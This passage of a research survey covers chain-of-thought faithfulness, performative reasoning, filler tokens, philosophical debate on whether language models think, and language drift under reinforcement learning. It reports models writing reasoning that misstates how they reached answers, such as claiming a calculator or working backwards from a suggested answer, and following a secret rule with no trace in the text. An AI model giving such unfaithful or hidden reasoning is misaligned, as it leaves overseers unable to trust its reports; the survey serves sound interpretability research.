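The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in unexpected contexts. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is the volume number added to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model had memorised a fact about digits and could apply it to a problem that wasn't written as a sum.

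Claude gave its account of the sum after the answer, so the account couldn't have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model uses it as input for everything that follows. It could therefore be a true record of how the model reached the answer, though this isn't guaranteed.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and its activations matched the steps it wrote. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. In the third, the prompt added that a person had worked the problem by hand and got 4. Because the model would next have to multiply the cosine by 5, it worked backwards from 4, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and arrived at the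 suggested answer. In radians, the cosine is actually about 0.755. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one.

Other researchers test for this without looking inside the model. They put a hint in the question, then check whether the answer moves towards it and whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of such studies since 2023, including work by Miles Turpin and by Yanda Chen, which found that models can leave out the real causes of their answers. If a hint changed the answer but isn't mentioned, the chain of thought is incomplete, though the rest of it may still have helped produce the answer.

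### How early does a model have its answer?

Boppana and colleagues measured how much work the text does in two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions, and at many points in each chain of thought they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

1. A probe predicted it from the activations.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer on the spot.
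3. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged whether it had committed to an answer.

If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model could already give its answer while its text still reads as if the model were deciding. The researchers call this performative reasoning.

It was common on the easier set of questions, which mostly test recall. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% from the start and never changed. On harder, graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved roughly together.

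The researchers measured the difference between how fast predictions from the activations and predictions from the text improved as the reasoning went on. A difference of zero would mean that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast between easy and hard questions.

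"Performative" is a loaded word here, because a person with a strong hunch about an answer may still check the alternatives and sometimes find a better one. On a question about Python programming, DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards an answer that was right for an older version of the language. At step 38, its text pointed out the difference between versions, and both the text and the probe changed to another answer. Signs of doubt or discovery in the text, such as backtracking, were more than twice as common in responses where the probe was less confident. These signs seem to reflect real uncertainty, although the researchers did not find that they consistently came before or after shifts in the activations.

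Another of their tests helps estimate how much the later text contributes. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was confident enough and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On the easier questions, a 95% confidence threshold cut the number of tokens by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the harder ones, an 80% threshold cut the tokens by half and also kept 97%. The model could therefore do without about half of its text even on hard questions, but it still needed the rest.

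Model size also mattered. The full DeepSeek-R1 could often answer the same questions at once, but the activations of the smallest related model, with 1.5 billion weights, showed little sign of its answer until the second half of its reasoning. If that pattern continues, more capable models will need written reasoning for fewer questions, and their text will reveal less about how they answered the others.

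### Can meaningless text help?

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models arithmetic problems and told them to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. In one version, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between the question and the answer. This filler was the same every time, so it carried no information about the problem. Each prompt included ten worked examples in the same format.

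The table shows the percentage of right answers for five of the models. The arithmetic problems combined five to seven operations, and the multiplication problems used four-digit numbers.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
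| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, going from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. That figure is less reliable because the researchers could not insert the filler into its reply themselves, which may have affected which answers they could count. GPT-5.5 got almost everything right without help, so these problems were too easy to reveal much about it.

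Filler may help by giving a model more room to compute, since the model produces new activations for every token. Baherwani and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen3-235B, which does benefit from other fillers, such as lists of animals, on some tasks. When the model counted variables in code, a probe read the right answer better from the activations over the animal names than from those over a less helpful filler.

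But extra room to compute can't fully explain why filler helps. In one multiplication test, filler still helped when the researchers prevented its tokens from drawing on the question, so the model could not have been working on the problem in those tokens. Filler can also change how a model responds. When the filler was a list of words, another model, Qwen3.5-397B, abandoned the short answer format, and its accuracy on multiplication fell to nearly zero. Still, the experiments show that a model can benefit from text whose content is irrelevant. In a related test, filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 follow a secret rule about its answers without any trace of the calculation in the text.

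Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling such text a "reasoning trace" or "thinking trace" and prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". The usual names imply that the text resembles the steps a person would take and shows how the model thinks. They consider this metaphor dangerous because it confuses people about how to use models and leads to questionable research.

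The filler results support them, as do the invented calculator and the small models in Zhao and colleagues' letter puzzles, which reached right answers through wrong intermediate strings. In each case, someone who took the text at face value would misunderstand how the model got its answer. But their objection would go too far if it implied that the text is never informative. On hard questions the text and the activations of DeepSeek-R1 advanced together, and in the square-root example the written steps matched the computation. The better policy is to treat a chain of thought as evidence that needs checking, especially when the question is easy for the model. (Whether the activations deserve the name "thoughts" is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

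### What does language do for thought?

People have long disagreed about whether human thought depends on words. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and contributes much less to thought than many suppose. By contrast, the philosopher Daniel Dennett speculated in 1996 that a mind with language may be so unlike one without it that we shouldn't call them both minds.

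In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Rothschild (2024) takes Dennett's side in this dispute and brings language models into it. Rothschild accepts that thinking is possible without words. Psychologists study babies' reasoning by watching where they look and what they reach for, and mammals and birds must predict causes, locations and other animals' behaviour to survive. The open question is how far such reasoning can go.

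The argument starts from the observation that AI systems without language have mastered chess, Go and face recognition, but only systems trained extensively on language can reason across many subjects and combine them. A chatbot asked what will happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg can put together facts about tables, paper rolls and gravity. Game-playing programs, by contrast, need far more practice than a person does to learn each new game.

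Rothschild explains this by saying that language compresses information. Half a minute of poor-quality video takes up almost as much storage as *War and Peace*. A video of someone stealing your bicycle includes the colour of the thief's coat and the movement of every leaf, whereas the sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" keeps only what matters. There are far fewer possible next words than next frames, which makes predicting the next word manageable. Language is also general, unlike chess notation, which is compact but can describe only chess.

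A system trained only on video would refute this claim if it could predict how people and objects would behave. So would a game player without language that learned new games as fast as people do. Rothschild first wrote the argument in 2024 and added in May 2026 that newer systems, including "world models" trained on video, would need discussion but probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

Another possible explanation for the same observation is that text contains a vast number of arguments, explanations and solved problems, as well as a compact description of the world. A model trained on text can learn from reasoning that people have already done, and ordinary video contains much less of it. If that is the main reason language models succeed, we can learn more from their success about the value of a written culture than about what language does inside one person's head. Rothschild leaves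 open how far language shapes human thought and how far thought shaped language.

The argument is compatible with the evidence for concepts that belong to no one language. It concerns what a model learns from, and a model could learn from English and Chinese text which distinctions are useful, then compute with those distinctions directly. Rothschild also cites the success of reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, as support. The filler experiments are consistent with this. Filler tokens help some models, but Baherwani and colleagues note that they help much less than a real chain of thought does on the same problems.

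## Would such inner states count as thoughts that language expresses?

Experiments on activations have found concepts that belong to no single language, and that change a model's answer when researchers alter them. Whether these concepts are thoughts, and whether the model's words express them, depends partly on what expressing a thought requires. (Whether models are conscious is a separate question.)

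Suppose a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain and it replies, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, use this exchange to ask whether the reply means anything. To count as expressing a thought, the reply may have to be caused by an internal state with the same content as the words. On the philosopher Paul Grice's view, the speaker must also intend to be understood.

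### Content, cause and intention

The first condition requires a state that is about Madrid and not only about the word "Madrid". Millière and Buckner add a third test to their two for a representation: the state must be capable of being wrong. Suppose a cell in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If it stands for whatever sets it off, it stands for "fly or bee" and can never be wrong. Philosophers usually solve this by appealing to function. The cell's function is to detect flies, because detecting flies helped frogs survive, so a response to a bee is an error.

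Training selects a model's internal states. Pretraining favours states that help predict words, which may give those states only linguistic functions. But some philosophers argue that later training on human preferences favours states that help produce factually accurate answers, and so gives them the function of tracking the world. There is also evidence that models store information about the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers could read the locations of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama 2, which had learned only from text.

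The closest evidence for the second condition is the experiment on the capital of the state containing Dallas, where swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". If Claude answers the question about Spain in a similar way, an internal state with roughly the right content causes its words. But for such a familiar fact, the cause could also be little more than a memorised link between "capital of Spain" and "Madrid".

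Grice's condition is much harder to meet. In 1957 he argued that a speaker who means something intends to affect the listener's mind by getting the listener to recognise that very intention. Stone and Stojnić give several reasons to doubt that chatbots have such intentions. Training rewards texts that people rate highly, whether or not they get a particular idea across. A chatbot might learn to favour the word "yes", for example. If a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds "I think it's P", it could reply "Yes, it's P" or "Yes, it's Q", depending on which is right, so the "yes" wouldn't signal agreement. An intention also commits someone to an outcome and rules out alternatives, and it isn't clear that a chatbot makes any such commitment when it chooses words.

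The rhyming couplets are a partial answer to this last point. Claude 3.5 Haiku activated "rabbit" before it began the line and then wrote towards that word, which is at least a simple kind of commitment, though very different from planning to change what a reader believes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that without intentions a model's words have no meaning. Their simplest example is "A bat is stuck in the window". Whether the speaker is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment seems to depend on which one they had in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the same is true of all words, because any string of letters could have belonged to a different language, and a speaker's intentions are needed to settle which language is in use.

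Stone and Stojnić reply with the case of a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. The nurse carries out a test at four and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, because the conventions of English gave the message a meaning for the nurse that the doctor never intended. This seems right, so Claude's sentence about Madrid can be true without expressing anyone's thought, and sensible output is not enough to show that a model thinks. A speaker can also have a mind without their sentences expressing what is in it, as in Goldstein and Levinstein's example of a person who knows no French reading French sentences aloud.

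People who assert something normally present themselves as believing it. That is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though it could be true, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on such sentences in *Assertion and Belief*. Most of the models treated them as odd, but accepted them more readily when the speaker wasn't asserting the first part. For example, a pupil who reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that" hasn't asserted that the gate is closed. When the models reasoned before answering, the worksheet setting raised their acceptance of such sentences by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for ordinary sentences.

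But the models didn't seem to reach these judgements by thinking about what Robin believed. As speakers, they would not use the odd sentence in certain situations, yet as listeners they accepted that someone in those situations might have said it. Some models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. These results show that a model can use the phrase "I believe" correctly by applying a rule about sentences. They don't show that models lack beliefs, because a philosophy student might mention Moore too.

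### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT has no thoughts to express. The argument has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

The two premises together imply that ChatGPT doesn't think. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct. They call an inference correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with.

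The first premise is based on the idea that a thinker can make many mistakes but can't get everything wrong. Stoljar and Zhang think that if none of someone's supposed beliefs ever supported any of the others, it would be better to conclude that this person wasn't thinking at all. They don't claim this is true by definition, and they allow for the ordinary biases that psychologists find in people.

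Stoljar and Zhang support the second premise by arguing that ChatGPT's starting beliefs, if it had any, would all be about statistical patterns in words. If it inferred "Madrid is the capital of Spain" from "the word 'Madrid' usually comes next", it would be confusing words with things. If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences might be correct, but it would be thinking only about words.

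This premise looks weak. If nearly everyone who writes about Spain's capital names Madrid, that is good evidence that Madrid is the capital, and people who learn geography from books rely on much the same kind. The experiments on activations also count against the premise, because the features for Texas seem to be about a place, and the model used them to find the state's capital.

Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise instead. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. They also borrow an example in which lions have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. One day the sand is slightly too shallow to trap a giraffe, and a lioness attacks and gets kicked. She still made an inference, though a bad one. Since inferring is a kind of thinking, they conclude that anything irrational in this sense must be a thinker.

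This reply is less decisive than it looks. We recognise the pupil's mistake as an inference partly because the pupil gets other things right, whereas Stoljar and Zhang are describing a system that never does. They could say that such a system makes no inferences, good or bad. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that a system might be neither rational nor irrational, and they propose that language models, if they think at all, think without inference.

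### Thinking by association

In associative thinking, one idea brings up another because the two are linked, as "Paris" brings up "France". The link isn't based on reasons, and reasons won't break it. If you eat lutefisk (a Scandinavian fish dish) and then vomit, the smell may disgust you for years, even after you learn that somebody had poisoned that particular plate. Extinction, in which you meet the smell many times without being sick, weakens such a link. So does counterconditioning, in which something pleasant or unpleasant becomes attached to the old link and changes its effect.

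Gottlieb and colleagues turn this into a test. If only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a step from one idea to another, the step is probably associative. They then consider four ways to change a model's behaviour:

- **More pretraining.** A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after reading enough text in which other words follow it. They class this as extinction.
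- **Fine-tuning on human ratings.** Low scores teach a model to stop saying "that's a stupid question". This resembles counterconditioning.
- **Changing the temperature.** This alters every answer at once, like putting electrodes in a brain, so it tells us nothing about any one step.
- **Talking to the model.** This looks most like giving it reasons, but its weights stay fixed during a conversation. If a model's beliefs are in its weights, nothing a user writes can become a belief, and so nothing can become the model's reason for changing its answer.

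The argument depends on the claim about talking. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar point by separating standing beliefs, which a model would store in its weights, from beliefs in current use, which would be in its activations. The activations do change during a conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues define thoughts to include passing judgements, so they need a reason for leaving such judgements out here.

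### A problem in many steps

A longer task tests both arguments better than a question about Spain. In an invented case, a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) has to repair a calendar that shows wrong dates. It runs the tests and finds that they fail only in leap years. It then finds that the leap-year rule leaves out 29 February, rewrites the rule and runs the tests again. One test still fails, so the agent looks for a second fault.

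Stoljar and Zhang's second premise fits this case badly. The failures in leap years support the conclusion that the leap-year rule is at fault, and most of the other steps are just as sound. The charge of confusing words with things is also weaker here, because a program is text. Beliefs about that text, and about what happens when it runs, are beliefs about the thing the agent has to repair.

The case is also hard to explain if models only associate. The weights stay the same, yet each test result changes what the agent does next. If the user explained that the last failing test was wrong, a capable agent could stop looking for the second fault, whereas an explanation like that doesn't change an associative reaction such as disgust at lutefisk.

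Gottlieb and colleagues have a better reply than the one about fixed weights. Some part of the agent might do the inferring without the agent as a whole doing so. Our visual system, for example, works out distances and shapes by something like inference, but we don't say that a person makes an inference every time they see a chair. A long chain of associations could also produce the same edits. The written steps won't show whether the agent is inferring, since Millière and Buckner report that models can do better after training on reasoning texts that are invalid or nonsensical.

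Better evidence would be an internal procedure that works the same way whatever it is applied to. "Curiosity killed the" leads to "cat" because of those particular words, whereas "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" works for any P and Q. Millière and Buckner describe a small network that learned to trace variables through computer programs. Given a = b and b = 7, for instance, it had to work out that a is 7. It began with shortcuts and ended with a general procedure that didn't depend on the particular variables or values.

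Some models trained on ordinary text have a general mechanism for simple logical arguments, but their knowledge of the world can override it when a valid argument has a false conclusion. People similarly accept a bad argument more readily if they already believe its conclusion. Current models therefore most likely combine association with some more general rules. If so, Gottlieb and colleagues are wrong that everything models do is associative, though much of it may be.

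### Beliefs, desires and plans

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They begin with representation, drawing five conditions for it from rival theories. A model's internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the model does, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. They argue that models meet all five. For the fourth, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3 was given the names of a few shades of red with their red, green and blue values. It could then match names to values for shades of blue as well, which suggests that it already represented how colours relate to one another.

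They use the same conditions to answer three objections. The first is that models trained only on text have no contact with the world. They reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model, so there is a causal chain, though a long one. A barometer can also represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. The second objection is that models learn only to predict words. They reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict words about it. The third is that models merely memorise. In response, they cite a version of Othello-GPT trained on games that started with three of the four possible opening moves. It did equally well on games that started with the fourth.

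However, belief requires more than representing the world. On one influential view, a system's desires are the goals its actions tend to promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to work. The calendar agent fits this description well, because it acts as if it wants the tests to pass and believes the leap-year rule is wrong.

Goldstein and Levinstein still leave the question open. The agent gets its goal from the user, and its memory may not outlast the session. Neither seems like a strong objection, since employees also work towards goals that others set, and a person who can't form new memories still has beliefs. A more serious problem is that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to identify any stable goal.

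One response is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so one may want to win at chess while another wants to write a poem. Another is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The second response is useful only if it predicts which answers will change and how, because otherwise any inconsistency can count as an attempt to please.

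Looking inside the model hasn't settled the question either. Millière and Buckner describe probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. When tested on the negations of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. They had apparently detected a feature that often goes along with truth, such as the sentence being simple and positive.

It also matters which system is supposed to have the beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan returns to an earlier warning that a bare language model "does not really know anything". Shanahan asks how we should use words such as "know", and rejects some readers' conclusion that a system built from simple operations can't have a mind. Shanahan also points out that the bare model does nothing until it is part of a larger system, such as a chatbot. If anything believes that the leap-year rule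 is wrong, the best candidate is therefore the whole agent, with its files and test results. Evidence about the agent doesn't automatically apply to the bare model.

### Must a thinker understand other speakers?

The philosopher Donald Davidson set a stricter condition in his 1975 essay "Thought and Talk", arguing that a creature can have thoughts only if it interprets the speech of others. He held that to believe something, you must understand that you could be mistaken, and so grasp the difference between what is true and what someone takes to be true. He thought we get that distinction from interpreting other people, because making sense of their words means working out what they believe and allowing for their errors.

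Models do some of this. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found that a probe could tell from the activations of six models whether someone sharing a piece of work wanted recognition or an evaluation. Three of the six still tended to respond to the surface of the message, for instance by criticising the code of a person who just wanted to share a finished project. Davidson also requires more than representing what someone wants, including understanding that the person might be wrong. The results on Moore's paradox suggest that models can judge a sentence correctly without working out what its speaker believes.

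Davidson's condition would also rule out thought in babies and most animals, which is a serious problem given the evidence that they reason. If he is right, though, we would need to revise the usual view that a thought comes first and we then put it into words, because there would be no thought without the practice of talking to others.

### Which disputes are about the word "thought"?

Millière and Buckner find that philosophers who know the same facts about models often disagree because they use different standards. The table applies four of these standards to the calendar agent.

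| What counts as thinking | Does the agent qualify? |
|---|---|
| One idea leads to another by association | Yes, if its internal states represent anything |
| It flexibly judges a new situation by its likeness to earlier ones | Probably |
| It applies a logical rule to sentence-like internal states | Unknown, though small networks come close |
| It takes its evidence to support its conclusion | Doubtful, since this may require beliefs |

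Researchers can resolve some of these uncertainties by testing whether the agent has a state that tracks the fault, whether altering that state changes the repair, whether the same procedure works on unrelated material, and how well the agent's goals survive a change of wording. But two people who agree on all of these facts could still disagree about what the word "thought" means, including whether association alone is thinking and whether a thinker must be able to interpret others.

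The choice of definition still matters because people use the word for different purposes. A programmer who wants to predict the agent's next edit needs only a loose standard, but someone deciding whether a chatbot can promise or lie needs one closer to Grice's.

The claim that models form concepts and put the results into words depends only on the first two conditions, content and cause. Neither condition requires the model to use words a person would choose. The evidence supports the claim for some answers, such as the one about Dallas, but not for every sentence a model writes.

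## Why does training pull a model's language away from ours?

A model's words can express its internal states even if no person would have chosen those words. Some models now write parts of their reasoning in mixed languages, odd phrases or near-gibberish, and readers also complain about the prose that models write for them. An obvious possible cause is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the final answer regardless of how the reasoning reads. That explains why a model's language can change, but not why it changes in a particular direction.

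### Odd language in models' reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* explains that the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero put no limits on its reasoning apart from a fixed format, because they thought human patterns might hold the model back. During training, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining data.

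For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for staying in one language:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words

If the target language is English and 180 of 200 words are English, the reward is 0.9. The developers tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion weights. The model's language stayed stable with the reward but grew steadily more mixed without it. Keeping the reasoning readable left results in mathematics about the same and made results in coding slightly worse.

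Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, note that bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, so it is unclear how far mixing languages counts as drift. Reinforcement learning can also push a model back towards familiar language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that during training, models' reasoning reverted to the language that dominated their pretraining, and their performance in less common languages fell badly.

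Some OpenAI models use stranger language in their reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published an o3 transcript containing the phrase "synergy customizing illusions", which Andresen discusses in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*. Sullivan and Koller reprint lines from GPT-5's reasoning, such as "Ear illusions", that appear beside ordinary remarks about finishing some code. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that words such as "disclaim" and "overshadows" sometimes appear in o3's more garbled reasoning, and that other words changed meaning during training.

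Sullivan and Koller also summarise a 2025 study by Jose, who found that reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages before reaching valid answers. When Jose removed those passages, the models did considerably worse. This suggests the passages helped the models even though people couldn't read them.

A later test casts doubt on part of that study. Anyone can run DeepSeek-R1, but researchers often pay a hosting company to run it. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated Jose's test of R1 on 100 graduate-level science questions, using a different hosting company. Another language model graded the text, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score fell from 4.3 to about 2.3, and no answer scored above 5. R1 also answered more questions correctly, 40.5% compared with 36.6%. On the questions where Jose's transcripts had been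 least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the new run.

Jose replied that the argument was convincing and that a badly configured copy of R1 had probably contaminated the results. He still finds it interesting that models seemed to get some use out of illegible reasoning, and he suspects that his results for Qwen, another family of models, depend less on the hosting company. He also points out that illegible reasoning could help a model and still be worse than the clear reasoning it might have written instead.

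The removal test has its own weakness, because deleting a passage removes its tokens as well as its content. Baherwani and colleagues found that some models benefit from tokens with no relevant content. A better test would replace the strange passage first with filler of the same length, then with a plain-English version. If accuracy held up only with the plain-English version, the strange words had an ordinary meaning.

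### A definition of drift and three theorems

Sullivan and Koller treat drift as a distance between two sets of probabilities. P is how likely people are to write a given combination of reasoning and answer, and π is how likely the model is to write it. For each question, the drift is

drift = Σ P(text) × ln(P(text) ÷ π(text))

where the sum runs over all possible texts. This is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and its unit is the nat. If people write a certain solution 10% of the time and the model writes it 1% of the time, that solution adds 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 nats. Sullivan and Koller then average over questions. Nobody can calculate P in practice, so they treat it as fixed but unknown and prove what must be true whatever it is.

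Their first theorem is that RLVR sets no upper limit on drift. The proof uses a model that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. As a growing share of responses comes from this model instead of the original, the expected reward never falls, because no answer could score higher. But the probability of every ordinary text shrinks towards zero, and the drift grows without limit. If the original model wrote exactly as people do and only one response in a thousand still comes from it, the drift is about ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

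The proof shows that the reward would not prevent this, but it does not show that training would lead there. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with the usual penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, but it replaced that version with the latest one every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the drift without limiting the total drift.

Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, limits how far a model can drift from human language, because it trains the model to imitate a fixed set of examples. The model can still drift far if the examples themselves are far from human language. Other models wrote most of the reasoning that Olmo 3 learned to imitate, so fine-tuning could spread a drifted style from one model to another. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuning run could drift further than a particular RLVR run.

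The third and most worrying theorem is that for any cap on drift, some higher cap allows a higher expected reward. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, and this perfect model assigns those zero probability, which makes its drift infinite. The highest-scoring model under a cap could therefore get a higher reward by becoming slightly more like the perfect one. That must take it over the cap, because no model under the cap scores higher. Sullivan and Koller conclude that RLVR can keep producing better models only if we accept more and more drift.

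### Must better answers be harder to read?

An example shows how little this theorem requires of the reasoning. Suppose that every question has one right answer and one wrong one, and that people are right 60% of the time. A model writes the same reasoning as people, with the same probabilities, but gives the right answer 99% of the time whatever it has written. The drift is then

0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 1.18 nats

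and all of it comes from the answers. Each further tenfold cut in errors adds about 0.92 nats, so the drift goes to infinity as the errors vanish, without a change to one word of the reasoning.

| Model | Drift in nats |
|---|---|
| Human reasoning, right 60% of the time | 0 |
| Human reasoning, right 90% of the time | 0.31 |
| Human reasoning, right 99% of the time | 1.18 |
| Human reasoning, right 99.9% of the time | 2.09 |
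| Writes just as people do half the time, and gibberish the other half | 0.69 |

The last row shows a further problem, which is that a model that produces gibberish half the time counts as having drifted less than one that reasons in perfectly human language and is nearly always right. The formula heavily penalises a model for almost never writing something that people write, including their mistakes, but barely penalises it for writing things people never would, as long as it still writes ordinary text often enough.

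Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They agree that all the drift in the theorem can come from the answers, but say it is still language drift. On a very hard problem, people mostly write faulty reasoning that leads to wrong answers. They argue that if a model wrote the same faulty reasoning and then gave the right answer, the words of the reasoning would no longer mean what they used to.

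That is a good description of a model that keeps the faulty reasoning. But a model could also write correct reasoning in ordinary language that people could have written but rarely do. Its drift would be high, because the formula counts a change of argument the same as a change of vocabulary, but anyone who knew the subject could still read the reasoning. Mathematicians had failed for 80 years to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but they could follow the model's disproof when they saw it.

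So the theorem doesn't show that better reasoning must become unreadable, though keeping reasoning readable could still limit how well a model can do. Sullivan and Koller say they haven't established how steeply the reward rises with drift on real tasks, and they haven't yet tested the third theorem by experiment. The loss in coding at DeepSeek fits the theorem, but a small loss in one 7-billion-weight model is weak support for a general trade-off.

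### Thirty training runs

If RLVR only permits drift, something else must produce it, and Sullivan and Koller think the cause is novelty. When a model can already solve a kind of problem, training only has to make its good answers more frequent, which requires little change in its language. But training on problems it can't yet solve has to find new behaviour, and nothing keeps its wording stable during that search.

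They tested this on three small models, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, for 30 runs in total. The models had only been pretrained, so these easy problems could stand in for the very hard ones that challenge leading models.

Sullivan and Koller measured legibility rather than drift itself. Their method was based partly on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), which tests whether a weaker model can continue a stronger one's unfinished reasoning. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. They then showed each fragment to three small chatbots, without the question, and asked them to guess the final answer. A guess counted if it matched the original model's answer, whether or not that answer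 was right.

The table's accuracy before training counts a model as right if either its first or last answer was right, because the untrained models kept going after answering and made up new questions. The last two columns compare how easily readers could follow the two kinds of reasoning, added up over all the cuts. A negative number means the reasoning from RLVR was harder to follow than that from fine-tuning.

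| Model | Right before training | Right after RLVR | Right after fine-tuning | Legibility to chatbots | Legibility to models from the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Qwen is the exception, as the novelty explanation predicts. It could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller found the same pattern when they compared versions of each model with similar accuracy.

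The drift was mild. One problem asks what John pays for dog grooming that costs $100, with a 30% discount. Llama trained with RLVR wrote "The cost of the dog is $100", although $100 is the price of the grooming, and then correctly answered $70. In another problem, Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, and the model wrote "2 - 25 = 23". A person can still follow both, but the model has started to use the phrase "the cost of the dog" and the order of a subtraction differently from how people do.

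The answers still depended on the written reasoning. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's reasoning with its reasoning about a different problem, the probability of its original answer dropped in every run. Models that depend on their written steps can therefore tolerate some change in the language of those steps, at least if the meanings shift along with the words.

For the last column, the readers were models of the same type from the other four runs with the same training method. RLVR-trained Llama and Gemma models followed one another's reasoning less well than fine-tuned ones did. The runs started from the same model and used the same problems, so Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, it would be harder to use one model to read another's reasoning.

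One exception among three models can't establish the cause, though. Qwen also differs from the others in its training data and accuracy, and correct reasoning may be easier to continue. The score could also depend on how early a chain of thought states its running totals, which has little to do with odd language. Gemma fits the novelty explanation less well, since it started with the lowest accuracy but drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely for the rewards to change it much. If so, models should drift most on problems that are new to them but that they can sometimes solve.

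*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found an effect in the same direction with a different measure. Training for correct answers alone lowered a legibility score by 2.1 points, while training the model to make real use of its written reasoning raised it by 1.5. These changes are small compared with the 94.1 scored by a model trained for both goals, and the reasoning remained readable even when only answers were rewarded.

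### Prose meant for readers

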